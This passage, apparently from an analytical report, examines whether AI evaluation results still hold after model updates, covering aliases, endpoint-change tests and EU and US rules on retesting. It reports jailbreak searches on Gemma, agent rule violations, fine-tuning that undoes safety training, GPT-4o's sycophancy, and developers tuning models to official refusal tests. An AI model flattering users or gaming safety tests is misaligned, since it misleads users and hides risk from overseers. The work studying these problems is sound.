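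Scores can also change because the grader has changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the newer version was clearly harsher or more lenient than the older one. The average shifts ranged from 19 points to 133, the largest being a drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. A school that switched between those two versions mid-year would have seen scores fall sharply even if its students' writing had not changed.

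The models' ability to rank essays changed far less. The correlation between Sonnet's grades and human grades was 0.51 before that update and 0.53 after it, and across the five pairs, the correlation with human grades changed by about 0.03 at most. The same update could therefore leave an ability almost unchanged but shift a propensity, here severity, by more than a tenth of the scale. Sunkavalli used a single provider's platform and couldn't separate the effects of new weights from those of new serving software, so the results apply to the models as customers received them.

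A school could detect such a shift by having both versions grade the same essays, and Sunkavalli also calculated how many essays this would require. Twenty would give at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100.

This matters for safety tests too, because Li and colleagues used language models as judges, as did Mitra. If the model that graded M's answers in January became harsher by April, M's score could fall without any change in M. Reynolds rightly lists the scorer among the conditions of a test. An evaluator who saved January's answers can have April's grader mark them again and see how much of the difference in scores remains.

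Correcting how a score is calculated can also make it misleading to compare two versions' results. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% although the models hadn't changed. Suppose one version had a horizon of 5 hours before the correction and its successor has a horizon of 5 hours after it. They look equally capable, but if the correction reduces the older figure to 4 hours, the newer version's horizon is 25% longer.

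### Whether "can" carries over better than "cannot"

It seems plausible that "M can do this" is more likely to stay true after an update than "M cannot do this" or "M is safe". Even for a single snapshot, the first claim is easier to establish. Reliable success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to show a capability, but failure with 100 prompts doesn't rule out success with the next. "M is safe" is also hard to establish because it covers all the conditions in which M will be used. Updates should make the difference larger, because developers usually try to keep a model's successes and fix its failures, as Bowman argued about successive generations of models.

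The example of M's 410 solutions appears to support this. April's M repeated 365 of January's 400 successes, or 91%, but only 55 of its 100 failures. But April's M solves 82% of all the problems, so learning that January's M solved a problem raises the chance of an April success by only about 9 points. Learning that January's M failed it raises the chance of an April failure from 18% to 55%. An old failure is less likely to be repeated than an old success, but it is more informative because it identifies the hard problems. On a test where M could solve only 5% of the problems, most of its failures would probably be repeated simply because nearly all the results were failures.

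Feng and colleagues' results provide a better test. They allow 13 comparisons, covering the three updates in the table above in every harness where both versions ran. The share of harmless twins that the agent completed changed by at most 7.6 points. The share of tasks with harm fell by between 6.7 and 58.6 points, and in each comparison it changed more than the share of twins completed. Completion was already above 80%, so it had little room to rise, but it could have fallen a great deal and never did. What an agent could do was therefore a good guide to what the next version could do, but how often it did harm was a poor guide to how often the next version would.

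In every generation of Gemma that Mitra tested, the search found prompts that got the model to produce harmful content, so the general claim that somebody could get Gemma to do this held throughout. But a prompt that worked on one version usually failed on the next. When the conditions that produce a behavior change, a capability claim can still hold if it requires only that some suitable conditions exist, rather than one specific set.

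The claim that a model is safe starts from weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' 80 runs, but the two wordings of each scenario are closely related, so they base their margin of error on 40 scenarios. A model that broke the rules in 8.81% of such scenarios would have a 2.5% chance of getting through all 40 without a violation, since (1 − 0.0881)^40 ≈ 0.025. They therefore give 8.81% as the upper limit on the violation rate, but only for the version they tested and scenarios like theirs. For a later version, the evaluator also has to consider that the update may have changed how likely the model is to break the rules, as GPT's rise from 6.3% to 21.2% illustrates.

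Safety that depends on inability is especially easy to lose in an update. If the January version of M never leaked a password because it couldn't complete the tasks in which a leak was possible, an update that makes it more competent could also make it dangerous. An evaluator who recorded only that M caused no harm would miss this risk, but one who also recorded that M failed harmless versions of the same tasks would know that its safety had never been tested.

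There are exceptions for both "can" and "cannot" results. "Can" results fail to carry over when a developer removes the capability on purpose or puts a smaller, cheaper model behind the same name. They are also less likely to carry over when the success was marginal, such as 3 runs out of 10. "Cannot" results carry over well when the update leaves the cause of the failure in place. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on transformers that answer in one pass applies to any weights, and a model that has never been given a confidential document still cannot quote it after more training on public text.

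The harm a mistake would do also affects what the evaluator should assume before she retests. If January's M could write working exploits, a security team should assume that April's M can too until somebody has good evidence otherwise, because the assumption is probably true and would do little harm if wrong. A customer who needs M to handle payroll can expect it to keep most of its abilities, but should still check the specific calculations the payroll depends on. If January's M couldn't write exploits, or broke no rules in testing, the security team should treat it as an open question whether that is still true after an update. Reynolds would base the amount of retesting on the stakes, how little the provider discloses about the change, and how broad a claim the evaluator wants to make. The security team should therefore run more tests after an update with no description than after one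 the developer has documented in detail.

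## Whether the system in use is the one that was tested

An evaluator has to know that the developer has changed M before she can ask how far January's result carries over. Customers often don't know, because their software sends M's name and a prompt and gets text back, and the provider decides which weights, filters and servers produce the text.

### Aliases and fixed identifiers

A provider promises to keep a fixed identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, attached to one snapshot, but it can move an alias, such as gpt-5, to a new snapshot. According to Google's documentation, which Abraham and Bucknall quote, a Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. An alias saves customers from editing their software whenever a new version comes out, but it can also switch them to a version they have never tried. The form of a name doesn't always show which kind it is. Since the Claude 4.6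 generation, Anthropic's fixed identifiers have had no date, so they look like aliases.

The name deepseek-chat is a clear example of an alias whose underlying model changed. It went into service in May 2024, and DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would stop working in July and would point to the model V4-Flash until then. If someone tested deepseek-chat in 2024 and reported only that name, readers can't tell which release the result describes unless they can match the test date to the release notes.

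DeepSeek later released a version of V4-Flash with the same architecture and size as the preview but new post-training. It updated the model only in its API and not in its app or on its website, so a programmer could not have tested the new version by trying the app.

Even a fixed identifier doesn't guarantee that the system in use is the one that was tested, because companies that host the same model can run it differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not. Together AI discloses that it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, while Groq runs the same model without disclosing the numerical precision.

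### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall wanted to know whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model that answers customers. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety reports. They also scored seven hosting services on four further questions. One person assigned the scores using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

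| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace a response back to an evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated snapshots, and the report doesn't specify which of these produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Such a maximum is useful to a security team that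 wants to know the worst case, but it isn't a measurement of the released model.

Chat products are even harder to trace. None of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed which dated snapshot its chat product used. Terms of service may also limit outside testing, since six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking directly or have rules against competing products that could cover benchmarking.

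These scores measure disclosure, so a low one isn't evidence that a company swapped models in secret. A second scorer might have judged some borderline cases differently. The zero in the last row is fairly reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples whenever all the companies scored zero on a question.

Even a dated identifier in a response is only the provider's own label. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, gives each deployed version a stronger identifier, a content hash, which is a short code calculated from the contents of files. Changing a single bit of the files would almost certainly change the code. An evaluator can record the hash in January and use it to call the same version in June. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, but the example shows that a working commercial service can tie a test result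 to one exact version.

### A change in the weights that the tests missed

Testing failed to catch the problem in the best-known bad update, and good records would not have prevented it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour to new post-training, which changed the weights. The changes to training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

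OpenAI's tests before release generally had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on those ratings.

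Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous snapshot, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the previous snapshot, the new snapshot, the new snapshot with a revised prompt, and the previous snapshot again. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user who complained on 26 April that GPT-4o had become flattering was right about the product, but could not have known whether the weights or the prompt had changed.

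### Worse answers from the same weights

In August and early September 2025, Claude models gave some customers worse answers because of faults in the software and servers that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, all in the system layer:

- A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers.
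- A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could contain Thai characters.
- A change to the code that picks the next token exposed a compiler bug, which could make the most probable token disappear from consideration. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the underlying problem.

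Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also blames noisy evaluations and privacy rules that kept engineers from reading many of the relevant conversations. It has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

An average can hide such a fault. Suppose M solves 80% of coding problems on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones, and 16% of requests go to the wrong ones. The average is then 0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 60 = 76.8%. The 3.2-point drop is within the margin of error of a 500-problem test. But Anthropic's routing tended to keep a customer's follow-up requests on the same server, so some customers could have had the 60% version for a whole conversation while others were unaffected.

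### Testing whether two endpoints match

An outsider can look for hidden changes to a model by comparing its answers with a reference set. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) makes this comparison a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to two endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests for a model), collects several answers to each prompt, and tests the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. The reference answers can come from published weights that the auditor runs herself, or from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

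She needs a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same token. If A and B are the two sets of answers, the distance between them is

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

Suppose every answer is one word. The first endpoint answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the second gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the first endpoint match with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, two from the second match with probability 0.5, and one from each match with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. So D is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the distributions were identical, D would be zero, apart from chance.

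To allow for chance, the auditor can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate D, repeating this process many times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, she concludes that the endpoints differ. When the endpoints are the same, this rule raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference.

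Gao and colleagues' test, using about ten answers per prompt, had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (altering word choices slightly so that software can recognise the text). It also detected a light fine-tune on code more than half the time, although it used only prompts to continue Wikipedia articles. In 2024 they applied a stricter version, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, whereas chance alone would explain fewer than one.

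Two endpoints can differ in the distribution of their answers without differing in capability. On a coding test, larger distances between distributions tended to accompany larger gaps in accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation in those gaps. An endpoint that solves the same problems but words its answers differently would rightly fail the distribution test, which checks whether the answers have the same distribution.

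### Cheaper tests and mixed traffic

Regular monitoring needs a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the endpoint reports for the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the earlier test. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities.

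Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text it outputs. They look for prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are practically tied. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in those scores has a large effect on which token is chosen. If an update moves the two scores apart by 0.01, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, a prompt that used to produce two different answers then almost always produces the same one.

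They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirms that one of these was a redirection of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method doesn't show whether the other seven were changes to the weights, the prompt or the hardware.

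A provider could also answer most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for this that works on models with published weights. The auditor asks the endpoint each question once, generates many answers with her own copy of the advertised model, and ranks the endpoint's answer among them by a numerical score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. In the paper's experiments, the test detected a partial switch to a quantized model more reliably than other methods.

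Honest providers choose different temperatures, default prompts and penalties for repeating words, which complicates all these comparisons. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test an endpoint against a range of legitimate set-ups. They first adjust for the temperature that best fits the answers as a group, then count the individual answers that are still very unlikely under the advertised model. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 apparently honest endpoints.

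With 200 requests, a tenth of them going to a substitute, the test nearly always caught a model from another company. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which it caught between 33% and 69% of the time in three of the four set-ups and almost never in the fourth. When Mei and colleagues applied the same range of legitimate set-ups to the rank test and to Gao and colleagues' test, neither detected the previous release on short answers. Mei and colleagues work for a company and adapted the rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The previous release is hard to detect because successive releases tend to write alike, but it is the substitute that matters most to someone who wants to know whether M has been updated.

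A pass can therefore be weak evidence that the model is unchanged. Suppose there is a 20% chance that M's provider has changed the model, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test has 77% power, a pass lowers the chance of a change to about 6%, but if it has 33% power, a pass lowers it only to 15%. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. It reports several clear mismatches but warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

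### What the auditor counts as the same model

An auditor who lists the legitimate set-ups has to decide what the capability claim is about. Mei and colleagues' list includes reduced-precision copies of the model. On Harding and Sharadin's view, rounding the stored weights produces a new model, so an endpoint could pass this audit without serving the model that was tested. On the system view, the list is much too broad, because changing the default prompt is enough to make a different system. The auditor can't settle this disagreement statistically, because she has to choose the list before she can calculate a false-alarm rate.

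None of this undermines the fixed-weights view's account of reference. "The snapshot that scored 400 in January" refers to one set of weights whether or not anyone can find it, just as "the person who posted this letter" refers to one person even if the letter is anonymous. A defender of the view could add that during Anthropic's faults, claims about Sonnet 4's weights stayed true while customers got worse answers. But the view doesn't give a customer a way to tell whether she is using those weights. If the developer has published them, she can run them herself or compare the endpoint with her own copy; otherwise, she depends on the developer's word.

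On the line view, she can at least tell which line she is using, because its name is on the bill. That helps little when the name is an alias, since what the line can do now depends on a version she can't identify. The system view comes closest to what she cares about, but of the things a capability claim might refer to, the system is the hardest to identify. For several weeks in 2025, Anthropic did not know that its servers were running Sonnet 4 in different ways. If "Sonnet 4" meant the whole service, including its routing, a claim about what it could reliably do needed to specify whether it covered the average request or the worst-affected customer's requests.

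Even without access to the weights, M's evaluator can make the January claim easier to use. Along with the score, she can publish the exact identifier, date, endpoint and settings, and a few hundred ordinary prompts with M's answers. In May, a customer can send the same prompts with the same settings and compare the answers. If they clearly differ, the January score is only evidence about a related system, and the customer should rerun the problems she depends on. If they match, she has some reason to rely on the score. How much reason depends on whether the comparison could have detected an update as small as the one she is worried about.

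## When laws and developers treat an updated model as the same model

After the developer retrains M in April, an evaluator can decide for herself whether to repeat January's test, but a regulator needs a general rule for when the developer must test again, revise its documents or notify someone. Many of these rules depend on whether April's M still counts as the model released in January. Because the purpose of that classification is to assign duties, the law can treat two versions as the same model even if they behave very differently, or as different models even if they behave alike.

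### One model from pretraining onwards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on providers of general-purpose models but doesn't specify when an update produces a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. The Commission acknowledges that techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends, so it interprets "model" broadly. It treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run that builds its general capabilities, and it considers the model to be the same one whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

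If M's developer fine-tunes M every week for two years, it still has one model in this sense, but if it starts again with a new large pretraining run, it has two, even if it calls both M. The rule resembles the version of the line view that relies on descent instead of names, and borderline cases are similarly hard to classify. If the developer distils M into a smaller network, for example, the student descends from M in one way, but it shares no weights with M and may have gone through a large training run of its own. The guidelines don't work through this case.

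Treating an updated model as the same model gives the developer more to do after the update. The developer must keep M's technical documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle. If M poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk.

The rule also affects how the developer counts the computing power used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. This total includes retraining. Suppose M took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and each later round of retraining takes 0.6 × 10^24. The total is 9.6 × 10^24 after one round and 10.2 × 10^24 after two, so the second round takes M over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission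 within two weeks of learning that this will happen. If the count restarted with every update, M would stay below the threshold.

A developer may argue that M lacks such capabilities despite the compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties don't apply to M, but the developer has to notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. An update can therefore lead the Commission to reconsider M's classification without making M a new model.

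The guidelines describe how the European Commission will enforce the AI Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, full enforcement, including fines, begins on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When another company changes the model

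An outside company that modifies M can become the provider of a new model. The Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses the test

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original.

M was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes M with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.6% of the original compute, doesn't become a provider, but one that uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40%, does.

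The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If a company retrains the whole network in the ordinary way, the number of parameters stays the same, so a third of the original compute means about a third of the original data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 5 trillion. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present.

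A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The company that used 5 × 10^22 FLOP on M would then exceed the threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and count as a provider, although it wouldn't if it knew M's actual training compute. When retraining takes M itself past 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a company without this information rises a hundredfold, even though M becomes subject to stricter rules at the same point.

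More seriously, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens restored what unlearning had supposedly removed from one model. That is less than a millionth of 15 trillion. The models in that study were small, but the result suggests that a company could undo M's safety training and remain far below the threshold. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and promises to judge each case individually. It could therefore still treat such a company as a provider, and the company would have no clear way to tell in advance.

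A company that does become a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has the most advanced capabilities, and the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's stated reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

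Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the compute test applies only to outside companies. If M's own developer retrains it using another 40% of the original compute, M remains the same model, but an outside company that does the same becomes a new provider. This makes sense as a rule about responsibility, because the developer already answers for M, but it would be arbitrary as an account of what M can do. Cases in which a customer fine-tunes M through the developer's own service are harder. The Commission would decide them individually, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

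### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the duties for these systems apply, a provider must put a system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

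Here, a capability claim refers to the deployed system together with its purpose. A new system prompt could count as a substantial modification even if the weights stay the same. Retraining does not have to count as one if the provider planned and documented it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a more developed version of the same idea to medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that follows it without submitting a new application. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

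Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new hospitals if each version finds at least 92% of the fractures in a test set of 300. The approval then covers versions that don't exist yet. It also supports an "every version" claim, because a version that fails the test never reaches a hospital. It is rare to know why every version in a model line has a capability.

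A test is less reliable when the manufacturer can repeat it on many versions. A version that really finds only 90% of fractures would have about a 14% chance of scoring 92% or better on 300 of them. If the manufacturer tested 12 such versions and the results were independent, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one would pass. A good plan would therefore require a stricter threshold or fresh test images.

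### When old evidence can replace new tests

The EU also has a voluntary code for models with systemic risk, which companies can sign to help show compliance. It contains the most detailed rules on reusing evidence from one model for another. Its drafters say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to update its risk report if something materially undermines its case that the model is acceptably safe. Further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can do this. Better test methods can too, even if the model hasn't changed. If the developer caused the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing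 the change. It need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

A developer can save more work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks. Suppose M's developer wants to use the January version as the reference for April's. It has to establish six things:

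1. The January version was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has the report.
2. The developer knows enough about the January version. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the January version's risks are unacceptable.
4. After looking for new risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which April's M could cause this kind of harm.
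5. April's M scores no higher than the January version on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small increase in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
6. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

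It must also leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. For example, suppose the January version scored 62%, 48% and 35% on three cyber benchmarks, and April's M scores 61%, 48% and 41%. The first two scores haven't risen, but the third is up six points, so April's M doesn't qualify unless the developer can show that the rise leaves the risk materially unchanged. A lower score on one benchmark can't make up for a higher score on another.

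If April's M qualifies, the developer no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to it for monitoring that risk. If it qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report that the code otherwise requires every six months for the developer's most capable models. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists an exemption from having independent evaluators test the model. The developer still has to run the benchmarks and look for new risks.

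The fifth condition allows evidence to carry over only to a version that is at most slightly more capable than the reference model. This is sensible for risks that depend mainly on capability. The code deals less well with propensities, because the sixth condition covers only known differences. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no release test for sycophancy. A developer in that position could honestly report that it knew of no relevant difference. The first condition also has a gap, because a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed a full assessment under the code.

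### Who decides what is substantial

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer's judgment. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for "substantially", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Two companies could therefore make the same update and only one would have to report it.

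Companies' own frameworks have combined numbers with judgement. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, it had to repeat its comprehensive risk tests for a model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered the tests. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last fully tested one, a series of small increases would eventually require retesting. If each release had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the total increase would be 3.4 times after three releases and 5.1 times after four, so the fourth would trigger the tests.

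Anthropic applied this rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4. In an addendum to the earlier system card, it explained that Opus 4.1 met neither condition and so did not need a new comprehensive assessment. It still ran a smaller set of automated tests and kept the same level of safeguards. Anthropic's stated reason for skipping the comprehensive assessment was based on how much had changed since the last one, while the smaller tests provided direct evidence about the new version. Anthropic has since replaced the rule with periodic risk reports.

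Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, used similar figures of a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version instead calls for regular tests of the company's most powerful models and of any model that might be far more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if they mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A rule based only on training compute would miss these deployment changes.

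### Three triggers and the problem of tuning to the test

Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "material change" rarely come with clear thresholds for behaviour. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system fully again |
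| Drift | A shift in answers to a large set of prompts, beyond a chosen limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They offer numerical limits only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter most. Their proposal fits services that a provider hosts itself better than it fits published weights, because anybody can modify published weights. They also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark hosted services in good faith, since many providers' terms discourage outside testing.

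The proposal is clearer than the term "material", but somebody has to test the system to find out whether the capability and drift triggers call for further testing, so the initial tests must be easy enough to run after every update. A trigger set at a five-point change in the average score would also have missed the update that took M from 400 solutions to 410, even though the results on 80 problems changed.

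The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have set off a drift trigger, because flattery changes the wording of many answers, but it might well not have set off a capability trigger. In that case, OpenAI would have had to revise its documents but not fully re-evaluate the model, which seems too little for an update that it withdrew within days.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the reference tests. Suppose an update lowers M's refusal rate on dangerous requests from 98% to 85%. If the developer then trains M on the 500 requests in the official test until it again refuses 98% of them, no trigger goes off, even though M still refuses only 85% of other dangerous requests. A developer who doesn't intend to cheat can produce a similar effect by choosing whichever candidate update scores best on the official test.

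They suggest changing the test questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, and they expect this to reduce the problem without eliminating it. New questions make it harder to compare scores over time, because a lower score might only mean that the questions are harder. An evaluator can solve this by testing both versions on the new questions, but only if the provider keeps the old version available.

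A provider can't avoid a component trigger by tuning the model to the tests, because the trigger depends on what the provider changed, not on any score. But Abraham and Bucknall's list of components doesn't include the weights. A retrained M that stays within the limits on the reference tests would therefore set off no trigger, and this is the case in which tuning is most effective. Adding the weights to the list would fix this with little added burden.

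### Responsibility and evidence can have different bearers

In the EU code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues state that the code uses "model" in two senses. When a developer assesses risk, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. It refers to a single version when a developer compares models, for example to show that one is similarly safe to another.

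A developer can be responsible for a model through every update even though a test result describes only the version tested. Similarly, a restaurant's owner is responsible for the kitchen through every change of chef, while an inspector's report describes the kitchen on the day she visited. If responsibility ended when a chef left, the owner could escape it by hiring a new one, and a report that claimed to cover every future kitchen would be worthless. For the same reasons, M's developer shouldn't be able to shed its duties by changing the weights, and a regulator shouldn't accept January's test as a test of April's M merely because both versions belong to one lifecycle.

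| Rule | What responsibility attaches to | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Everything the provider develops from one large pretraining run | The versions the provider assesses over time |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | All versions that contribute to the risk | One version compared with another |
| AI Act on high-risk systems | The deployed system and its purpose | The system as assessed, with its planned changes |
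| FDA change plans | The device and the versions its plan allows | Each version that passes the plan's tests |
| SB 53 | New models and substantially modified versions | The version released |
| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | The deployed system | The system before and after a change |

Treating the model and the system as separate bearers doesn't settle where one ends and the other begins, and this boundary can decide who has to act. Sun and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether a company has modified a model or only the parts around it. If a bank adds a document search to M and the combination gives dangerous advice, M's developer may have evidence about M alone, while the bank has a system that nobody has tested as a whole. The EU code applies only to models, but it reduces this gap by requiring developers to account for foreseeable software around them.

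It also requires a developer's report to list the versions on the market and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. A single report can then include evidence about several versions without implying that they are interchangeable. The AI Office receives the full report, but customers may see only a summary. No company that Abraham and Bucknall examined gives outsiders a way to check whether an answer came from the version that was evaluated.
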